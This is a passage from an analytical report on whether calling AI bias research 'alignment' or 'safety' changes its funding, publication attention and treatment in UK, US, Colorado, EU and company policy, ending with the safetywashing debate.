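The first three come from AISI, which chose them to illustrate the range of its awards. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, described Kong's and Jiang's projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* described the last two. Duchi's project comes closest to demographic bias, because a system that learns people's preferences may learn some groups' preferences better than others', but the project description doesn't mention that issue. Some of the other 53 awards could also deal with bias.

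Philanthropic funding can be equally narrow in scope. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on the projects he wanted to fund, Christiano defined alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". He limited the funding to work on existential risk and explicitly excluded AI "causing short-term problems". He also wanted projects to advance alignment more than they advanced AI in general. A project to make a commercial chatbot less sexist could meet his definition of alignment and still be ineligible for the money.

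These funds are not necessarily large. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the area's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. A bias researcher who expected the alignment label to open a very large new source of grants could have been disappointed. AISI now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

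### Funding for fairness

Fairness research has attracted comparable sums without using the alignment label. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon each planned to spend about $10 million over three years on a joint programme, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). For the last of three rounds, NSF set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million. In 2022 it chose thirteen proposals to receive up to $9.5 million in total, or about $730,000 each. Amazon paid part of the cost but did not choose the proposals.

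The Alignment Project was larger in total, but the fairness programme's grants were probably larger on average. This comparison can't show how either label affects funding, because the programmes began about five years apart, in different countries, and invited different work. Each also provides only part of the funding for its subject.

The fairness call was also broad. According to Columbia Engineering's *NSF Program on Fairness in AI in Collaboration with Amazon* (2021), its topics included social biases and ways to reduce them, transparency, explainability and accountability. A researcher studying how to explain a model's decisions could have applied for fairness money then and might describe similar work as alignment now, so labels can bring work into fairness programmes as well as take it out.

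Amazon has funded both fairness and alignment research. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, backs the Alignment Project, a British fund. The last deadline for proposals to the American fairness programme was in August 2021, and NSF now marks the call as archived. The Alignment Project began almost four years after that deadline, so it can't have caused the fairness programme to stop. The two programmes don't show whether Amazon's interest has moved from fairness to alignment, because a company can support both and they don't show how its total spending on either has changed.

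Political pressure could give researchers another reason to change a label. Silva and Oduro (2026) warn in *Whose Safety?* that research and policy merely associated with diversity, equity and inclusion are under attack. A team might drop the word "bias" to protect a grant even if "alignment" brought no extra money. If an agency ended grants with "bias" in the title and kept similar ones with "alignment", that would be much better evidence of a label's effect than a comparison between two separate programmes.

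### Bias work under the name of safety

Canada is a useful comparison because one organisation there supports both alignment and bias research. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, backs the Alignment Project and runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the programme awarded $700,000 over two years to a project called Mitigating Dialect Bias. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC) shares the cost.

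The project concerns Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak. Models trained on standard English often mistake it for toxic or offensive language. A social media company that relies on such a model may remove harmless posts. The researchers plan to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin and a free toolkit for checking and correcting models, with help from a network of citizens in Nigeria.

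CIFAR called the dialect project AI safety, not alignment. Its alignment money went to projects such as Jiang's, which concerns failures so rare that ordinary testing will never reveal them (CIFAR, 2026). Jiang and Kong each received $165,000 for one year, with the option of a second. Even though the dialect project has "bias" in its name, it received $350,000 a year, about twice as much as either of them.

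This shows that bias researchers can get safety funding without presenting their work as research on misaligned goals. It doesn't mean that studying bias is an advantage in a Canadian application, because the dialect project has six members in Canada and Nigeria, while the alignment awards went to individual professors, who also received computing resources.

The programme's definition of safety made this possible. Its directors said they would focus first on current and emerging risks rather than possible threats to human survival, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. That article lists bias and discrimination among the near-term risks. CIFAR then invited social scientists and humanities scholars to propose work on social, ethical and governance questions in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025).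 It funded eight such projects, according to Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026).

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as covering any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, and this definition fits the Canadian programme well. This gives the shared-category claim some practical support when the category is safety. The alignment fund that CIFAR also backs has a much narrower scope, so a bias team in Canada would have had more to gain from calling its work "safety" than "alignment".

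### Has safety research crowded out ethics?

Silva and Oduro's study offers the best evidence on research attention. They collected papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to sort 69,290 papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, based on titles and abstracts. They then used a newer version of the model to remove papers for which ethics or safety was only a side issue.

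This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The numbers for the first and last years, with shares calculated from Silva and Oduro's counts, were:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |

The number of safety papers grew enormously and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also nearly quadrupled, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Papers focused on race grew slightly faster than the conferences did, but there were only 17 at the start, too few to draw much from the difference. About 40% of ethics papers concerned fairness and discrimination throughout the period.

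Ethics did lose ground at the conferences where most technical researchers publish. In 2025, 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences were about ethics and 6.4% were about safety. The three ethics conferences published 377 of that year's 1,213 ethics papers, which kept the overall share of ethics papers up. A researcher who attended only the large technical conferences could reasonably have felt that safety was displacing ethics.

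The figures also can't show how much ethics research there would have been if safety research hadn't grown. Some people who joined safety projects might otherwise have studied fairness, and others might have worked on making models faster. A stable share rules out a large overall decline in ethics research, but it might still have grown more without the growth in safety.

The counts also don't show that the word "safety" attracted researchers. Growth sped up between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580 as researchers turned to large language models. Nearly three-quarters of safety papers dealt with interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) or alignment training. Only 28 concerned control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The arrival of powerful chatbots gave researchers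 a great deal to interpret, red-team and train, whatever they called the work.

### What counts as a safety paper?

Silva and Oduro classified papers by content, not by the label their authors preferred. Their safety category included general research on how models represent information, even if it used toy models. Some of the growth in "safety" may therefore come from people who never described their work as safety research.

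Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety more broadly, to include robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers across the two studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27.3% in that category, with 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, at 81.1%.

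Someone who wants to show that safety research is large or small can choose a definition that supports the claim. This matters for a funder that uses paper counts to decide which subject is neglected. Under a broad definition, safety may look well studied even though the particular problem the funder cares about receives very little work.

The definitions also affect Silva and Oduro's findings about race. Their rules classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Most bias papers would therefore count as ethics, however important their findings were for safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely on three other measures, which they consider independent of the categories.

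Two of these measures, where papers were published and the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, are fairly independent. The three ethics conferences published only 2.5% of all the papers, but 139 (55%) of the 254 focused on race. Of those 254 abstracts, 245 used only the language of ethics, three used the language of safety, with or without the language of ethics, and six used neither.

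The third measure is how often safety papers mentioned race. Eight of 2,182 did, six of them only in passing. The number is low partly because Silva and Oduro's rules had already put most papers on bias in the ethics category, so the result depends on their categories more than they suggest.

### Do authors rename racial bias?

The vocabulary count is the most direct evidence on relabelling. Only three of the 254 abstracts used safety terms for racial bias, and there should have been more if many researchers were presenting it as a safety problem to get published. Even researchers who showed that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English described the harm as an ethical problem, though they could reasonably have called it a safety failure.

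Silva and Oduro checked the labels with a second model, Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed on the vocabulary for 96% of the 245 papers that both considered focused on race. That is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every paper had the same label. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

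Here κ was only 0.46, and chance alone would have produced about 93% agreement. However, one of the researchers examined the 11 disagreements and sided with the original labels every time. The count of three papers could still be slightly off, but the practice would be common only if many papers had been mislabeled.

A bigger limitation for the question of alignment is that the study recorded the words authors used for the harm, but authors can use "alignment" for the remedy instead. For example, the title *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* uses "alignment" for the training and "bias" for the problem. An abstract about race that did the same could count as using only the language of ethics, even though it presented bias mitigation as alignment.

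This may explain why Dönmez and Falenska found so much work on bias in their review of alignment research. Both results can be right, because researchers can apply an alignment method to racial bias without claiming that racial bias is a safety problem.

The count of three also does not cover papers on gender, or any work in workshops, journals and company publications. Relabelling, in the sense of describing the harm in safety terms, appears rare in peer-reviewed conference papers on race. A company selling a bias tool has different incentives from an academic whose reviewers already know the fairness literature.

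### Do the two communities work together?

A shared label might also attract attention by bringing researchers together. Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics as two tracks of research on alignment, but found that their authors seldom collaborate. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then classified each paper by its keywords:

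safety score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A score of 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. The 609 papers (9.5%) with scores in between were mixed. They scored each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection.

Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also reported that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. All three figures fit together if every 100 collaborations consisted of about:

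- 47 between two safety researchers
- 36 between two ethics researchers
- 17 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher

This leaves no separate place for mixed authors, who had used keywords from both subjects and made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. The calculation must have either left out their collaborations or assigned them to one side. The divide between specialists is real, since pairing the pure safety and pure ethics authors at random would keep only about half of collaborations within a community. But the headline figure makes the field look more divided than it is, because it doesn't show the mixed authors as a separate group.

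Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the two communities depend heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide between the two fields. It comes from a few very prolific co-authors, as in many research networks.

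Researchers can use each other's ideas without writing papers together. Karvonen and Marks applied a technique from research on chatbot refusals to hiring bias, and a bias researcher could do the same after reading a safety paper, without meeting its authors. The co-authorship network can therefore show that collaboration is limited, but not that ideas fail to spread. It also doesn't compare researchers who adopted the alignment label with similar ones who did not, so it can't show whether the label helped anyone find collaborators.

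### Why papers can't settle the question of money

Counting safety and ethics papers doesn't show how much money each subject received or why. A large grant may produce one paper or twenty, and researchers can write papers without a grant.

The two publication studies also can't be used to judge the newest funding, because they end in 2025 and Amii announced its Alignment Project awards in February 2026.

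Funders have better information. AISI holds more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, including those it rejected. It could identify the ones about demographic bias, check whether reviewers rejected any as out of scope or as weak, and ask the applicants whether they had previously sought fairness funding for the same work. If some had changed only the title, the funding decisions on their two applications would be better evidence of the label's effect than another count of papers.

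## Does the label change what governments and safety frameworks cover?

Being part of "AI safety" has done little to protect work on bias. In 2025 the British government excluded bias from its AI institute's focus, and the American government removed both fairness and safety from the skills its own institute expected of its partners. Changes in political priorities explain the American decisions better than the label does. A narrow definition of safety seems to matter more in the EU's code of practice for large AI models and in companies' safety frameworks. Most of the companies' frameworks don't commit the company to act when a model discriminates.

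In principle, the label could help or harm bias work. A government that favours AI safety might fund bias tests because they count as safety work, and they would then last longer than they would under their own name. Or an institution could define safety as preventing catastrophes and leave bias to somebody else, so that safety work continued while bias work disappeared. Most of the decisions depended on the word "safety" rather than "alignment", so they are only indirect evidence about the alignment label.

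### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute will focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

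Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias in the first place, and ten days later the government took that position. In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". But Fortune (2025) reported that the old institute had focused partly on risks to society, including bias. Kyle's claim about the centre of the work could still be true, but ending that partial focus would be a change.

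In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias elsewhere. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and a separate effort helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. This resembles the division of labour suggested earlier, in which one body handles biased hiring screens and another handles dangerous agents. It need not harm work on bias if the other programmes have enough money and staff, but Kyle gave no budget or staffing figures for them in the statement or the letter.

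Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The government chose a narrower word instead of keeping "safety" and defining it narrowly, perhaps because "safety" seemed broad enough to include bias, as it does in the Canadian programme that funded research on Nigerian Pidgin. The renamed institute launched the Alignment Project five months later, so Fortune was wrong to suggest that it no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running out of control. Research on alignment in the narrow sense therefore continued after the name change, but the institute's stated focus no longer included bias.

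The same Labour government was in office before and after the decision, so a change of government doesn't explain it. American politics might have had some influence. Days before the decision, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *How AI safety is dying in government*, 2025). Kyle's stated reasons, though, were national security, crime and what the public expected of such an institute.

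### Washington drops "safety" and "fairness" together

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In early March 2025, under President Trump, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. The old one had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in models' outputs. According to Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, the new one omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and prioritized "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes the change more broadly, as an instruction to remove the three terms from the partners' objectives.

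Presenting bias research as safety work protects it only while safety has political support, and safety was not popular with the new administration. A researcher who had relabelled a fairness project as safety in 2024 would have found neither word in the agreement a year later. In February 2025 Axios had reported that the AI Safety Institute was a target of mass firings of federal employees on probation, which included most of its staff because the institute was new. The Commerce Department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the AI Safety Consortium, its group of outside partners, became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported.

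The word "bias" stayed in the new agreement, but its meaning changed from unequal treatment of groups of people to a model's political slant.

### The case against "woke AI"

Conservative critics argue that attempts to remove bias often build contested political views into a model and make it less accurate. President Trump adopted this argument in his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). He reasoned that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, so they need reliable answers, and that developers who build in a social agenda can distort those answers. His main target was "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). He defined it to include suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how people of each race or sex appear in a model's outputs, building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and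 discriminating by race or sex.

Trump gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures users requested. Another refused to create images celebrating white people's achievements but created them for other races. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example closely resembles the 2024 failure of Google's Gemini, in which a correction meant for ordinary pictures probably produced historically inaccurate ones.

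Research on hiring supports the argument better than these anecdotes do. In the tests described earlier, Karvonen and Marks found that recent models often favoured Black candidates, as did Gao and colleagues. Neither study shows that bias mitigation caused these gaps, but a critic who thought developers had overcorrected would have predicted them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly alleged that DEI in AI models could result in "algorithmic discrimination", according to MeriTalk.

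The concern about accuracy also has a mathematical basis, because fairness measures can conflict with accuracy and with each other. Conservatives can reasonably ask why a software company should settle those conflicts for all its customers, especially without telling them.

### Neutrality also requires choices

The accuracy argument fails where bias and inaccuracy are the same fault. A program that calls a female engineer a nurse makes a factual mistake, and teaching it to go by her work makes it both fairer and more accurate. Smith's title calls AI bias a matter of science, which is right for cases like this. But science can't determine whether an employer should give up some accuracy to equalise selection rates. The accuracy argument therefore applies to removing cues that remain reliable when people use the model, and is a weak objection to removing spurious ones.

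Critics also reply that nobody can build a language model without making choices about values. Preference training rewards some answers over others, and a company that skips it still has to choose the text its model learns from. Trump's order requires models to give priority to "historical accuracy", which settles how to draw a Viking but not the sex of a nurse in a bedtime story. A developer could match the sex ratio of real nurses or avoid gendered pronouns, and neither choice would misstate a fact.

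The order's two aims, truth and neutrality, can also conflict. Suppose a student asks whether American employers favour applicants with White-sounding names. An accurate answer would mention the field experiment in which human recruiters favoured them by a small margin. A developer worried that any mention of racial bias might look like DEI could train the model to avoid the subject, which would make the answer less truthful. The order permits ideological judgements that the user asks for, so a developer could defend the accurate answer, though a cautious one might not want to risk a contract over it.

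The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objected that companies would have to fit their models to federal agencies' definitions of truth and neutrality to win contracts. It predicted that this would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. It made this prediction a week after the order, before agencies had detailed rules to apply, so whether it came true would depend on how they used their discretion.

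### What federal agencies now require

Trump limited the order to AI that the federal government buys and wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how private companies' models work. Agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

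Detailed guidance followed on 11 December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. Digital Policy Alert still listed the guidance as in force after that deadline, in *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

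Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits the phrase "such as DEI". Taken literally, it applies equally to a model steered to the right. Agencies must ask for documents that many developers already produce, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model and its known risks. They can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules, such as the EU's or Colorado's.

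Vought suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics for the bias tests. Researchers use the same design to test for racial bias by changing only the name on a résumé, so the method can serve people with opposite political aims.

The same is true of alignment in the broad sense. A company is aligning its chatbot with a goal whether it trains the chatbot to avoid gender stereotypes or to satisfy Trump's order. Vought uses the word when he tells agencies to check the "alignment" of free open-source models with the two principles. Calling bias mitigation "alignment" can't protect it from political opponents if they can just as easily use the word for undoing that work.

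The guidance may change less in practice than the order's title suggests. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor can also satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its choices, for example by disclosing the model's instructions. Allowing this is sensible whatever one thinks of DEI, because a customer who knows about an adjustment can object to it.

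### Colorado replaces its discrimination law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act explicitly addressed bias. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

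The legislature replaced the law weeks before it was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives people information and a chance to appeal, but removes the requirement that companies take care to prevent discrimination. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank applicants and rejects a woman partly because she ranked low. The employer must have posted a notice about the program. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the program played. She can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must have the authority to overturn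 it and must not simply defer to the program.

This could help an applicant whose record contains an error. It is less likely to expose discrimination, because someone reviewing one woman's application can't see that the program misses twice as many suitable women as men. The employer would have to compare results across many applicants to find that out. The 2024 law's impact assessments might have revealed such a gap, but the new law doesn't require them. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes the lost duties as "important safety and testing requirements", although the original law explicitly addressed discrimination.

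Discrimination remains illegal. Under the new law, a court can hold both the developer and the employer liable under existing anti-discrimination statutes, dividing liability according to each one's share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature provided $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee.

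The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's draft rules of October 2026 kept that date. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules.

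### Is bias mitigation deceptive?

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy that could affect bias mitigation well beyond government contracts. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could be breaking the law against deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to another order, from December 2025, in which Trump told the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

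Under the reasoning set out in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, a law against algorithmic discrimination could lead a company to distort accurate outputs because they give statistically uneven results for different groups. If the company does this quietly while advertising its system as accurate, it deceives its customers and breaks federal law, even if it was only trying to obey the state. A state can't force a company to break federal law, so the state law has to give way.

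The FTC claimed that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' outputs. The text of the new law, which Polis signed almost seven weeks before the FTC's announcement, gives little support for this, since it requires notices, records, corrections and human review. Ordinary discrimination law might still lead an employer to adjust a hiring program, but it would put the same pressure on an employer whose managers read every application themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that even the 2024 law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias.

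The argument for overriding state law has another weakness. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by being truthful about what its model aims to do. An employer has not been misled if it buys a hiring program knowing that the vendor adjusted it to reduce group differences. If a clear explanation is enough, the vendor can obey both state and federal law, and the conflict between them largely disappears.

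In a joint comment with others, the digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF considers this a judgement about viewpoints, which would violate the constitutional protection of free speech, and thinks compulsory disclaimers would worsen the problem. This objection doesn't depend on the merits of bias mitigation, since someone could find Gemini's pictures of history absurd and still not want a federal agency to rule on them.

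### Would another name have helped?

A different name would probably not have helped much in Washington. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that the FTC's proposal also refers to a Trump order on lending and to the administration's rejection of "disparate impact" liability in that field. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. The change in policy could also benefit banks that don't use AI. Many fairness tests measure this kind of unequal effect, so the administration had reason to oppose them whether they were called fairness, safety or alignment work.

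Bias work lost ground both as part of AI safety and under its own name. NIST's safety institute included it and Colorado had a law devoted to it, but within about fourteen months it had lost its place in both. This is not a controlled comparison, because a state legislature and a federal agency face different pressures. But it fits the view that opponents objected to the work itself and were not much influenced by its name.

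The label could have mattered more in Britain, where the government stayed the same, but Kyle presented the new name as a description of priorities the institute already had. If that is accurate, the name didn't cause those priorities. It could still have later effects, for example if researchers who study bias stop applying for jobs at an institute with "security" in its title.

### How the EU separates discrimination from systemic risk

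The EU's AI Act deals with discrimination in two sets of rules. The first covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come from the models' advanced capabilities. The second covers "high-risk" uses, including hiring and lending, and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

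A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, lists four risks that every developer who signs must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so discrimination can still qualify. But they have to give it the same attention as the four listed risks only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk.

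The code is better evidence for the effect of a narrow definition than anything in the American decisions. Discrimination became less prominent while the rest of the safety work continued, and no European election took place between the two versions. But companies and governments lobbied over the text, so the definition may have resulted from political pressure rather than been an independent cause.

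An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, the rules that deal most directly with biased hiring. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment delays bias checks by more than a year, but it equally delays requirements on accuracy, security and human oversight, so it is hard to read as a decision against bias work in particular. European discrimination law continues to apply to employers in the meantime.

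The Act also covers the data needed to measure bias. A company can't tell whether its program rejects Black applicants more often unless it has some information about race, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the proposal that led to the amendment, the European Commission sought to extend this permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use them. That would make more bias tests possible without requiring anyone to run them.

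### What company safety frameworks leave out

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which specify the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they must add once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Silva and Oduro, drawing on a 2026 report by Yoshua Bengio and others, found that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discriminatory harm, so under those frameworks a model could systematically disadvantage Black people in hiring or housing without its developer having to respond.

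Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. The framework from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. We would need records of actual reviews to know whether including discrimination in these frameworks has ever stopped or changed a product.

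Other companies can reasonably defend having no threshold for discrimination in their frameworks. A threshold suits dangers that appear only when a model becomes capable enough, such as useful advice on making a pathogen. Bias also occurs in weak models, so a company can test for it before every release. Some companies test for political bias this way. The lack of a discrimination threshold does not prove that a company ignores the subject.

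But a trigger doesn't have to depend on capability. A company could promise not to sell a hiring product if its interview rates for equally qualified Black and White candidates differed by more than five percentage points. It would have to choose the measure, the groups and the margin in advance, and design the test carefully, because the prompt can change the result. In the experiment by Karvonen and Marks, Mistral's model would have passed with a short prompt and failed once the prompt included details about Meta.

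Silva and Oduro think the frameworks also influence research, because they help determine which tests people build and therefore which projects can get funding and publication. This is plausible, but they infer it from the frameworks' contents and don't trace any test or grant to a framework. The effect inside a company is easier to see. If the safety framework is the only document that commits managers to delaying a release, an employee who finds a dangerous capability can cite that commitment, while one who finds discrimination has to persuade managers to delay it.

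## What do AI safety and AI ethics critics object to, and what are the replies?

Some AI safety researchers object to calling bias mitigation "safety" or "alignment" because they think it obscures the work of preventing catastrophe. Some AI ethics researchers object to the word "alignment" because they think it makes conflicts over power and law look like engineering problems. Others would rather bring the two kinds of work together. Much of the dispute is about the word "safety", but most of the arguments also apply to "alignment".

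### Separate names for separate risks

Yudkowsky made the case for separate names in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor. He said people need one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. His argument has three premises:

1. Extinction and unfair lending are different risks.
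2. It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.
3. A shared name encourages people to think about both problems in the same way.

He left the third premise unstated, but he needs it to conclude that the names should be separate.

One reply is that people can put very different things in one category without confusing them, as hospitals do when they treat both broken legs and pneumonia. The second premise also holds better for some tasks than for others. Group DRO and minimax regret training are closely related, so a researcher choosing a training method may learn something by considering demographic cues and wrongly learned goals together. Someone deciding what to test for will learn less, because auditors know which demographic groups to compare but have no list of the goals an AI system might acquire.

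The third premise has some support, because the University of Oxford's profile of Gorman put Aligned AI's gender-bias tool and its algorithm for wrongly learned goals under one heading.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gave Albergotti the simpler advice to be more precise. People worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, which they can do whether or not "safety" remains a broad category.

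Albergotti added that the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He thought combining AI's problems would expose work on nuclear and biological weapons to political fights about diversity. That prediction looked reasonable a year later, when NIST dropped safety and fairness together. But Colorado replaced a law that dealt with discrimination under its own name, so separate names might not have protected either kind of work.

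Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history, telling Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Her account may be true of those teams, but it doesn't fit the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which listed fairness as a related but separate problem. The two groups used "safety" for different work, so the word's history can't show which meaning is better.

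Yudkowsky also guessed at a motive, saying that most people in the field of AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk and were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to kill that work. There is little evidence for this. Brian Christian and the alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who took the risks of advanced AI seriously, were mainly responsible for broadening "alignment" between 2020 and 2022. Researchers on racial bias have rarely adopted the language of safety in their conference papers.

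### The safetywashing charge

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares misleading claims about alignment to greenwashing. Its example is Chevron, an oil company that spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. As alignment attracts more money and attention, more people have reason to exaggerate their contributions. A commenter recalled often hearing the word "safetywashing" while working on AI ethics in 2018, so the complaint may have started in that field.

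The post's own example from AI is a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the safest path to general intelligence. Other people concerned about extinction soon extended the charge to bias. They argued that the public takes "safety" to mean protection from serious danger, and that it is easier to make a chatbot inoffensive than to make a very capable system safe. A company that calls the easier task "safety" gets credit for the harder one, and then has less reason to attempt it.

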